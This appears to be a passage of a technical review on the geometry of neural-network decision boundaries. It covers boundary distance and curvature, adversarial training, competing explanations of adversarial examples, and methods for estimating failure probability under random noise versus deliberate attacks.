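Janiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical jump was steeper in larger models. In OLMo, it was almost absent before training and grew sharper as training progressed, though it levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. They also saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and do not explain why. Fahradyan and colleagues later found massive activations at every token in Gemma 3, a newer generation than Janiak and colleagues could have tested. If the older Gemma models have them too, massive activations alone do not produce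 stable regions.

How long the output stays flat depends on where the activation comes from. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) started from several kinds of activation in a small GPT-2 model and moved each in random directions. The output stayed flat for longest around activations the model had produced from real text. The plateaus were weaker around random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations, and around synthetic vectors assembled from components of real activations. The model thus seems most resistant to these changes on the kinds of text it normally processes.

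Later studies using other methods also support the existence of such regions. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports that activations in the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B tend to follow a self-correcting path, although this was observed in a projection from 4,096 dimensions down to two. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) examines steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It reports separate basins along the steering directions. Adjusting the vector's strength to carry activations from one basin to the next switched the model's output language more reliably than using a fixed strength. This result fits a landscape of flat areas with abrupt edges, but the evidence that the edges sharpen with model size still comes mainly from the two model families that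 Janiak and colleagues measured.

### Little warning before the jump

Flat interiors protect ordinary inputs from small changes, but they also remove the gradual fall in confidence that would signal a nearby boundary. Two scores can have the same boundary and the same gap of 10 at distance t = 1, yet differ greatly in steepness at the boundary. The straight line F = 10t has slope 10 everywhere, while F = 10·tanh(10t) has slope 100 at the boundary and is flat far from it, because tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

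| Distance from boundary | Probability, straight score | Probability, flat-then-steep score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
| 0.3 | 0.953 | 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.9995 |
| 0.02 | 0.550 | 0.878 |

A monitor that flags outputs with a probability below 0.9 catches inputs within 0.22 of the boundary under the first score, but only within 0.022 under the second. The gradient is no better as a warning, because it is close to zero where the curve is flat.

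Whether this matters in practice depends on how well confidence predicts errors in real networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, the loss on held-out images eventually began to rise, even though the error rate on them was still slowly falling, to 8.3% at the end. Growing scores can produce this pattern. If every score doubles in a two-class problem, the loss on an image that was on the wrong side by 3 rises from 3.05 to 6.00, and the network's confidence in the wrong answer rises from 95% to 99.8%. The loss on an image that was on the right side by 3 falls by only 0.046. At an error rate of 8.3%, there are 11 correct images for each mistake, and their combined reduction of 0.5 does not offset the increase of 2.95, so the average loss rises.

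Confidence can still be useful for ranking. Doubling every score in a two-class problem does not change which inputs have the smallest gaps, so the least confident outputs may still be the most likely errors even when the stated probabilities are far too high. An engineer can therefore choose the cut-off from errors on held-out data, without trusting a figure such as 90%. Flat interiors make ranking harder. In the table, inputs at distances 0.3 and 1 differ only in the sixth decimal place under the second score, so any unrelated variation between images could hide the difference. The CIFAR-10 result comes from a single training run and does not measure how well confidence ranked the errors, so it is stronger evidence against the stated probabilities than against the ranking.

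Confidence on the training data is an even poorer guide. In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy and plotted its last hidden layer in two dimensions. The training cats and dogs formed two clusters with a wide gap between them, although the network confused cats and dogs more often than any other pair on test images. It recognised only about 87% of test cats, compared with about 96% of test images in its best class. A version saved earlier in training, at 99.87% training accuracy, still had many training cats on the dog side of the boundary. Plots from earlier in training can therefore show which classes the network tends to confuse, though not which individual images it will get wrong, and a developer who keeps only the finished network can't make them.

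## How near and how curved the boundary is around ordinary inputs

A classifier's score can be flat around an image that is still only a tiny step away from another class. Paiton and colleagues measured the size of that step for ordinarily trained and adversarially trained versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly.

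For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They then searched for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50 directions. As with DeepFool, the lengths are upper bounds on the true distances.

The paper presents the ResNet-50 results as accuracies after changes of a given length. Dividing these by each network's test accuracy, 95.25% for the ordinary one and 90.83% for the adversarially trained one, recovers how many of the 100 images kept their label:

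| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the ordinary network, about half the images lie within roughly 0.1 of the boundary. A step of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by less than half a grey level out of 255. The boundary is farther away along the tenth direction than along the first, but still within 0.25 for 89 of the 100 images.

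A linear classifier could not have 50 such directions. With ten classes, nine hyperplanes separate the predicted class from its rivals, and a change to the image affects a score gap only if it has some component along one of nine weight-difference vectors. Each direction the search finds uses up one of the nine dimensions these vectors span. Once all nine are used, moving in any perpendicular direction leaves every gap unchanged and never reaches the boundary, apart from small effects of the limits on pixel values. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for each of the 100 images, and stopped there only because they had set that limit, so the boundary around these images must be curved.

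They also drew 100 random directions within the space spanned by the perpendicular changes and measured the distance to the boundary along each. For one image's 50-dimensional space, the average distance was 0.093. Across images, the distance grew smoothly as they added dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. These results count against the older ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they sit on sharp protrusions of the boundary. The averages include only directions in which the boundary lay within the valid range of pixel values, which for the ordinary network could be as few as 40% of them. The boundary is probably farther away in the excluded directions, so the averages make it look closer than it is.

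The result is less clear on MNIST. The ordinary network's boundary lay within a distance of 2 for 491 of 500 test digits, but a step of that length, spread evenly across the pixels, changes each one by 18 grey levels. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. In six-dimensional subspaces, the boundary was outside the valid pixel range 90% of the time. The evidence for a large space of very short routes to the boundary therefore comes mainly from CIFAR-10.

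### Measuring the bend

The curvature of a boundary in a given direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) compute the curvature along a direction v that lies in the boundary as

κ = vᵀHv / (||v||² ||∇F||),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, which describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place. Take F = x₁² + x₂² − 4, whose boundary is a circle of radius 2. At the point (2, 0) the gradient has length 4 and H doubles every vector, so v = (0, 1) gives κ = 2/4 = ½, as it should.

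At each point, a decision boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. For CIFAR-10 images, there are 3,071. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the shape operator. Curvature is computed from second derivatives, which in a ReLU network are zero except at the corners, where they do not exist. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 with ELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and measured curvature around 50 images.

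Curvature here is positive where the boundary bends towards the image, as if to wrap around it, and negative where it bends away. At the boundary point nearest the image, the distance between them limits positive curvature but not negative curvature. If that distance is 0.1, the boundary cannot bend towards the image more tightly than a circle of radius 0.1, because another part of it would then be closer.

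Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The average curvature was stronger on the boundary between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images, and stronger in the subspaces the search found than in random ones. In the ordinary network, the average curvature tended to be negative.

Fawzi and colleagues had described a much flatter boundary. They measured its curvature at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two older networks, LeNet and NiN, and found that the large majority of principal curvatures were close to zero. The two descriptions are compatible because 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 in the input space, so a boundary can be flat in nearly every direction and still curve strongly in the few that an attacker would look for.

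Those few directions are partly the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 training images and found that the boundary was also unusually curved along them around images the network had never seen. For LeNet, the part of a typical adversarial change that lay within the 200 strongest shared directions had 0.64 of the change's length, compared with 0.25 for random noise. These directions made up 6.5% of the dimensions but contained 41% of the adversarial change's squared length, so they explain a good deal of the vulnerability, though not all of it.

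Fawzi and colleagues also report a bias towards negative curvature near natural images and use it to detect adversarial examples. The signs in one of their paper's tables are the reverse of those in the text, apparently by mistake. Their detector was more than 95% accurate on one ImageNet network, GoogLeNet, but was less accurate on larger adversarial changes.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas, including the one Fawzi and colleagues used for principal curvatures, give wrong answers even for a sphere. The errors they list are large, but they match what one extra eigenvalue would contribute. In an n-dimensional input space, the boundary has n − 1 principal curvatures, but the older formulas produce n values. The extra value belongs to the direction of the gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and the others are correct for a sphere. The extra value could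 distort an average curvature, but it doesn't undermine the finding that most directions are flat.

### What changes when training changes

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images. In the table above, the median distance rises from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1, while ordinary accuracy falls by 4.4 percentage points. The distance increased more for WideResNet-70-16 than for ResNet-50. The two architectures had very similar boundary distances without adversarial training, so the training method had a much larger effect than the architecture.

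Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, most clearly in the directions that the search had found. Some of this flattening may reflect the boundary's greater distance from the images. Curvature has units of one over length, so enlarging the whole boundary tenfold around an image would make every distance ten times larger and every curvature ten times smaller without changing the boundary's shape. Paiton and colleagues compare curvatures without adjusting for distance, so their comparison does not separate a change of scale from a change of shape.

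The effect can extend well beyond the changes used in training. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They measured the distance to the boundary separately for coarse patterns, which vary slowly across the picture, and for fine ones. The distance increased most for fine patterns, even though the ordinary network's boundary in those directions was already much further away than the size of the training changes. They conclude that moving training examples slightly in some directions can make the network suddenly insensitive to changes in other directions.

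The changes that fool an adversarially trained network also look more meaningful. Paiton and colleagues show ships that such a network classifies as cars after the change adds wheel-like shapes. One ship could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, but a horse still clearly looked like a horse after a change of length 1.2. A larger distance to the boundary therefore doesn't always mean that the true class is in doubt.

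In ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the variety of classes near an image for eight of the ten categories. In WideResNet-70-16 it did so for only six, and for cats the variety rose in one architecture and fell in the other. The mistakes nearest to an image may therefore change with the architecture even when the average distances barely change.

Other training choices change the size of the boundary. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the boundary's surface area, which they call its volume because the surface has thousands of dimensions. A thin layer extending ε on either side of a surface of area A has a volume of about 2εA, so they can estimate A from the share of random points that fall within ε of the boundary. They draw 100,000 points in a region and use a quick attack to look for another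 label within ε of each. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, especially where the score is nearly flat and the gradient vanishes, so the estimate is a lower bound.

They varied dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step, and trained ten networks at each setting. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the area near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The area between classes generally increased with dropout. In fully connected networks, the pattern was inconsistent. On MNIST, more dropout reduced the area between classes under one training algorithm and increased it under another.

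A decision boundary with a small area can still lie close to the images in a dataset. A heavily folded boundary can be far from every image while a single flat one passes very close to them all. Burfitt and colleagues' results relate boundary area to accuracy on new images, not to how much those images can change before the classifier mislabels them.

### Whether bending brings the boundary close

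*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are "too linear" to resist small changes. This is nearly the opposite of what the measurements might suggest, which is that the boundary is close because it is curved.

Consider a linear score w·x + b, and suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to move each value up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

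ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If an attacker can change each of n inputs by up to ε, a linear score whose weights have average size m can shift by up to εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, if every weight has size 0.5 and ε is one grey level (1/255), the attacker can shift the score of an image with 3,072 values by 6.0. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is only 0.11, smaller by a factor of √3,072 ≈ 55. A network can therefore seem almost immune to random noise and still fail against a change of the same size in a chosen direction.

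However, high dimension alone does not let a small perturbation change the classification. If the evidence for the correct class has size μ in each of the n values, the image's own score is about μmn, so the attacker needs ε to exceed μ, however large n is. The argument works when the evidence is faint or confined to a few pixels while the weights are spread over many.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the argument to derive the fast gradient sign method, which Burfitt and colleagues also use. The method takes the gradient of the loss at the image and moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. A network built from maxout units, another piecewise-linear design, misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The high success rate of a single linear step is evidence that the gradient at the image remains useful all the way to the boundary.

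*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption by computing every border between linear regions along a line through input space. If the network were linear over the whole step from an image to its adversarial example, both would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the line towards the adversarial example crossed more borders than a line in a random direction. According to the paper, this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

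If a path from an input to the decision boundary crosses many borders between linear regions, the network is not exactly linear along that path. The crossings are weaker evidence against approximate linearity, because they hardly matter if the gradient changes only slightly at each one. The region migration that Humayun and colleagues observed would also put more of these borders on any path to the decision boundary.

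A flat boundary can pass arbitrarily close to an image, so closeness doesn't require non-linearity, though the 50 perpendicular routes found by Paiton and colleagues do seem to. Paiton and colleagues also report that more strongly curved boundaries go with greater vulnerability, but adversarial training changes both distance and curvature, so their comparison does not show which causes the other.

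### Tilt, fragile features and interference

If flat boundaries can be close to the data, something other than curvature must explain why. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary is tilted relative to the data. Suppose all the training examples of one class lie at (1, 0) and all those of the other at (−1, 0). The scores F = x₁ and F = x₁ + 10x₂ are equal on every example, but the first classifier's boundary is at distance 1 from the data and the second's is at about 0.1. The second is closer because the large weight on x₂, which is 0 in every example, tilts the boundary toward the data.

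Real networks do not seem to tilt freely in this way. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed all fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these images became insensitive to fine detail, and its boundary moved far away in the corresponding directions. For a linear classifier, the reason is that each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weight on a coordinate that is always zero never changes. Paiton and colleagues' 50 directions are also evidence against tilt as a full explanation, since one tilted hyperplane per rival class would yield at most nine.

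A tilted boundary is more plausible when the neglected coordinate varies a little and that variation helps predict the label. This leads to a second account, in which networks rely on predictive features that a small change can erase or reverse. The boundary is then close because the network uses real information that people ignore.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the boundary tends to lie closer to inputs along directions that help distinguish the classes. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on artificial data in 100 dimensions, only one of which carried information about the class. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that dimension and 12.4 by the shortest route through the other 99. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close for coarse patterns and distant for fine ones. When they exchanged the coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new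 networks, the directions in which the boundary was close largely switched as well.

The low-detail CIFAR-10 experiment also supports this account, since removing the information removed the sensitivity. The most curved shared directions found by Fawzi and colleagues resemble small edge detectors, which are also useful for recognising objects. But these results explain in which directions the boundary is close better than they explain how close it is. A predictive feature could still require a visible change to reverse it, as one does in the artificial example. The results also don't establish that people cannot see the predictive features, since coarse patterns are visible.

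A third explanation is that features interfere with one another inside the network. A layer with m units can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If the network estimates a target feature by projecting the layer's activations onto that feature's direction, the result is the target's value plus the value of every other feature multiplied by its overlap with the target.

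Suppose 200 other features each overlap the target by 0.05. On a normal input, perhaps three of them are active with value 1, which adds at most 0.15 to the target's reading. A ReLU with a threshold of 0.2 removes this interference. An attacker who shifts all 200 features by 0.1, each in the harmful direction, adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.0, well above the threshold. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear explanation, with overlaps in place of weights. The ReLU keeps the interference from affecting the network on ordinary inputs, but this also means the interference doesn't show in the output until it exceeds the threshold.

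Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe this mechanism and add that it compounds with depth, because unwanted activations in one layer become inputs to the next. The most direct experimental support comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built artificial settings with controlled amounts of superposition and showed that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. The attacks they found by repeated gradient search lined up with those predicted from the overlaps. They also found that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

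A mechanism that is sufficient in an artificial setting may not operate in a large trained network. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the features in such networks are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. These estimates are hard to check. The survey cites a result in which sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into features, scored almost as well on several standard evaluations when their directions had barely moved from their random starting values as when they were fully trained. Overlaps calculated from such directions would be poor evidence about what makes a real classifier fail.

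These three accounts can all be partly right. A network may learn a faint but predictive feature, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, and combine its features in a nearly linear sum. The interference account is the most specific, because it predicts the attack direction wherever the features are known. The predictive-features account has better evidence from networks trained on real photographs, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues changed the data and found that the boundary changed accordingly.

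### Equal accuracy, different boundaries

The tilted classifiers also show why accuracy doesn't determine the boundary. The two above and a third, F = x₁ − 10x₂, all classify every example at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) correctly, so they have the same accuracy on any test set from the original camera. Suppose a new camera raises x₂ to 0.2 in every image. F = x₁ still makes no mistakes. F = x₁ + 10x₂ gives examples at x₁ = −1 a score of 1 and gets that class wrong, while F = x₁ − 10x₂ gives examples at x₁ = 1 a score of −1 and gets the other class wrong.

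Trained networks show milder versions of this. The wide gap Yao found between the training images of cats and dogs came from gradient descent with a gradually decreasing learning rate, and this method also kept most of the test images apart. Training the same architecture with Adam, or with ordinary gradient descent at a small learning rate, also separated the training images cleanly, but many test images lay on or across the boundary.

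Network size also affects the decision boundary. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. Yao reports that Somepalli and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to unstable decision boundaries in networks near the transition from too few parameters to more than enough.

Away from that transition, average distances may be fairly repeatable. Paiton and colleagues trained their MNIST networks from five random starting points. The boundary distance for a given digit image varied less between the five networks than between images within one network. This suggests that some images are consistently closer to a boundary than others, so an engineer could learn something about a retrained network from its predecessor. It doesn't show that the boundary lies in the same direction each time, since two boundaries can be equally far from an image on opposite sides.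 They relied on the MNIST result to justify training each CIFAR-10 network only once, so they did not measure how much boundary distances for photographs, which are much shorter, vary from run to run.

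## From boundary distance to failure probability

A decision boundary can lie very close to an input even when a random change to that input is very unlikely to cross it. The boundary distance depends only on the smallest change that reaches the boundary, while the failure probability averages over all possible random changes. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines this probability as the chance that, after a random change to a given input, some wrong class's logit equals or exceeds the correct class's. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, argues that this kind of robustness is more practical than worst-case robustness because many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level.

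### Random noise and a flat boundary

Suppose noise adds an independent normal draw, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, to each of an input's n coordinates. Let the boundary be flat and at distance d, and let u be the vector of length 1 that points straight at it. The noise r changes the label when u·r is greater than d. The rest of the noise only slides the input parallel to the boundary. Since u·r is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, it is itself normal, with variance σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²) = σ². The failure probability is therefore

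Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The number of dimensions does not appear.

If a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072 values, lies at distance d = 1 from the boundary, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of σ√n ≈ 5.5, but its component towards the boundary is typically only about 0.1. To cross the boundary, that component must be ten standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 8×10⁻²⁴. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) proves that for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, the noise needed to change the label grows as √n times the boundary distance. For this image, that means noise with a length of about 55.

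The formula can also be used to estimate the distance to the boundary from a measured error rate. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the example of a linear model that makes errors on 1% of noisy copies of an image when σ = 0.1. Since Φ(−2.33) = 0.01, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. For most of the test images in that paper, the relationship between distance and error rate was close to the formula's prediction, even though the networks were not linear. This check requires an error rate high enough to measure, so it does not show that the formula holds at 10⁻²⁴.

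### The answer depends on the assumed noise

Only the ratio d/σ matters, and the probability changes extremely fast with it. For the same image at distance 1:

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 8×10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 3×10⁻⁷ |
| 0.3 | 16.6 | 4×10⁻⁴ |

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies the failure probability by more than 10¹⁹, so an engineer who knows the boundary exactly but is unsure which value of σ applies cannot usefully estimate the failure rate.

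In the ordinary ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured, about half the images were within 0.1 of the boundary. For an image at exactly that distance, noise with σ = 0.1 would change the label 16% of the time. With σ = 0.02, about five grey levels, the probability falls to 3×10⁻⁷, although the noise is still eleven times as long as the distance to the boundary.

Real disturbances seldom have a single σ. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) points out that noise may be stronger in the dark parts of a picture and that motion blur may depend on an object's speed. If the noise is a mixture of several normal distributions, the overall failure probability is the sum of each distribution's failure probability, weighted by its share of the mixture. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) applies this rule to electricity grids. Suppose a camera has σ = 0.1 in 99%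 of its pictures and σ = 0.3 in the other 1%. The overall failure probability is then about 4×10⁻⁶, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of pictures with the larger σ.

The noise may also be stronger in some directions than in others. A boundary at distance 1 in a direction where σ is 0.1 is ten standard deviations away, while one at distance 2 in a direction where σ is 0.5 is four. The second boundary is farther from the input but much more likely to cause a failure.

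### Correcting for a bent boundary

Structural engineers face the same problem when they calculate the chance that random loads and material strengths make a structure fail. They rescale the inputs so that each has a standard deviation of 1 and find β, the shortest distance from the average input to the failure surface. For the noisy image, β = d/σ. When the surface is almost flat, the failure probability is about Φ(−β). *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) explains this first-order method.

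This estimate assumes a flat boundary. If the boundary bends away from the input, the failure region is smaller than assumed, so the estimate is too high, which is the safer error. If the boundary wraps around the input, the region is larger and the estimate is too low. *Marginal and total exceedance probabilities of environmental contours* (2020) states the same rule in terms of convex and concave failure regions.

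In 1984, Breitung derived a correction that uses the principal curvatures κᵢ of the boundary at its nearest point:

Φ(−β) × (1 + βκ₁)^(−1/2) × … × (1 + βκₙ₋₁)^(−1/2).

Here κᵢ is positive where the boundary bends away from the input, which is the opposite of Paiton and colleagues' sign convention. *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction* (2020) gives the formula in this form and uses it for composite materials.

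The correction comes from averaging over the sideways part of the noise. If the noise moves the input sideways by uᵢ in each direction i, the boundary there is farther away by about s = ½(κ₁u₁² + κ₂u₂² + …). For large β, the tail of the normal distribution shrinks almost exponentially, so Φ(−(β + s)) is roughly Φ(−β)e^(−βs). Each uᵢ is normal with standard deviation 1, so the average of e^(−βκᵢuᵢ²/2) is (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2). Multiplying these averages over all directions gives Breitung's product.

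Let β = 3, and suppose the boundary has curvature 0.02 in 50 directions and is flat in the rest. With σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 away and curves like a circle of radius 5 in each of those 50 directions. The flat formula gives a failure probability of 0.00135. If the boundary wraps around the input, each of the 50 factors is 0.94^(−1/2), and the probability rises to about 0.006. If it bends away, each factor is 1.06^(−1/2), and the probability falls to about 0.0003. These two probabilities differ by a factor of 20, even though the bend in any single direction is too slight to notice. The square of each uᵢ averages 1, so the 50 directions together shift the boundary by about ½ × 50 × 0.02 = 0.5, which turns a distance of 3 into 2.5 or 3.5.

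The correction does not depend on σ, because rescaling divides the distance by σ and multiplies each curvature by σ, which leaves the product βκᵢ unchanged. While the approximation holds, more noise therefore increases the failure probability for a given boundary only through Φ(−β).

### When the correction fails

*Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) lists known weaknesses of the common second-order formulas, including poor accuracy with many variables or with negative or very uneven curvatures, all of which can occur in image classifiers. Suppose β is still 3 and the boundary has a curvature of only 0.001 in all 3,071 directions. If the boundary wraps around the input, Breitung's formula gives a failure probability of 0.14, while averaging the exact normal tail over the sideways noise gives 0.07. If it bends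 away, the formula gives 1.4×10⁻⁵ and the exact average is 2.9×10⁻⁶. In each case the boundary shifts by about 1.5, which is too large relative to β for the exponential approximation to be accurate. In the earlier example with 50 directions, the formula was off by 2% in one case and about 27% in the other.

The formula divides by zero when βκᵢ = −1. This happens when the boundary curves around the input as tightly as it can at that distance, like part of a sphere centred on the input.

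In ReLU networks, the curvature at the nearest boundary point is normally zero, so the correction has no effect, even if the boundary has a corner a short distance away. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) also describes these methods as less effective when boundaries are irregular.

The Lamarr Institute's *Robust or vulnerable* describes a way to detect bends in the boundary without second derivatives. The method releases randomly moving particles from an example and counts how many touch the boundary. For a flat boundary, the share is 2Φ(−d/σ), where σ is the spread of their final positions, because a particle that touches the boundary is equally likely to finish on either side. A different share indicates a bend. The researchers found that even robust networks have locally sharp boundaries, so adversarial training does not guarantee that the flat formula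 will be accurate.

Both formulas also require the true nearest point, which an attack can miss. If the attack returns β = 5.5 when the true value is 5, the flat formula underestimates the failure probability by a factor of 15.

There may also be several failure regions. In the exclusive-or network, the point (0.5, 0.5) lies midway between two parallel boundaries, each about 0.35 away. With σ = 0.1, the region beyond each boundary adds 2×10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, so a calculation that finds only one misses half the failures. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) handles a similar case with two equally near points by adding their contributions. When one region is clearly nearer, it usually accounts for most of the failure probability, but enough farther regions can together match it. About 43 separate regions at β = 4 contribute as much as one at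 β = 3, and a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 possible wrong labels for every image.

### Instability that random noise does not detect

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, study networks that withstand large random changes and yet fail under tiny deliberate ones. They call this the paradox of apparent stability. Their group, which includes the Edinburgh mathematician Desmond Higham, first considers one input at distance d from a flat boundary, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around it. When R is at least d, the chance that the noise changes the label is at most

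½(1 − d²/R²)^(n/2),

which shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. For 3,072 values and noise ten times as long as the boundary distance, the limit is about 10⁻⁷. For noise five times as long, it is about 3×10⁻²⁸.

Their second model adds a distribution of inputs. The examples of each class fill a ball of radius 1, and the two balls' centres lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at a distance ε from it. The balls overlap, but in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so almost every example is on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of about ε. With ε = 0.05, examples spread evenly through the balls, and 150,528 dimensions (the input size of common ImageNet networks), the paper's theorems imply that a deliberate step of length 0.1 can change the label of practically every example, while random noise from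 a ball of radius 2.5 causes an error with a probability of at most 2×10⁻⁷.

The effect disappears if typical examples lie close enough to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues replace the balls with two half-balls whose flat faces meet at the boundary, which puts typical examples at a distance of roughly 1/√n. The chance that noise changes a label then stays above zero however many dimensions there are. Their printed lower bound is too high, apparently by a factor of two. It exceeds one half for strong noise, which is impossible because noise is as likely to push an example away from the boundary as towards it. But a direct calculation supports their conclusion, giving a limiting chance of arctan(R)/π, which is a quarter when R = 1. They conclude that random tests miss the instability because of the gap between typical examples and the boundary. This agrees with the flat formula, in which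 noise rarely changes a label if σ is much smaller than the distance.

Another theorem covers curved boundaries that never tilt too steeply away from a plane. For noise ten times as long as the boundary distance, the tilt has to stay below about 6 degrees. If the tilt can exceed 45 degrees, the bound loses the part that shrinks with dimension and shows only that noise cannot reach a boundary farther away than the noise's length. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about strongly folded boundaries, and evidence about real networks has to come from experiments.

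For three datasets, Sutton and colleagues trained a small network on each of many two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks. They attacked each correctly classified image by moving it along the gradient of the loss until the predicted label changed. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes, drawn from balls with radii of up to ten times the attack's length. The last three columns give the share of these images for which at least one of the 2,000 changes caused an error. All figures are for images not used in training, and those for the first three datasets are medians over several two-class problems.

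| Dataset | Images the attack fools | Noise 2× attack length | Noise 5× | Noise 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% |

Random testing misses most of the vulnerability, especially on the larger ImageNet pictures. Even when it finds errors, few of the random changes cause them. At ten times the attack's length, 83 of 2,000 random changes caused an error for one cat picture, and only 4 of 2,000 did for one aeroplane picture.

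But the right-hand column also shows that the flat model can be badly wrong. If the attack's length were the true distance to a flat boundary, a single draw would cause an error on a CIFAR-10 image with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷, so 2,000 draws should produce errors on no more than about 0.02% of the images. The observed figure is 40.6%. One likely reason is that the attack follows a single direction and overstates the distance. If the true distance were 60% of the attack's length, about one draw in 2,300 would cause an error, and more than half the images would fail at least once. Bends in the boundary and additional failure regions could also contribute. To explain the few ImageNet failures by overstated distance alone, the true distance would have to be less than a tenth of the attack's length, so the flat model may be wrong for those images.

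Sutton and colleagues infer that the boundary comes close to an image in only one or a few directions, but their experiment is also compatible with the 50 short perpendicular routes to the boundary that Paiton and colleagues found in a different network. A random change in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length within any given 50-dimensional subspace. Noise twice as long as the attack therefore moves the image only about a quarter of the attack's length within that subspace, and would usually miss a boundary that was close in all 50 directions.

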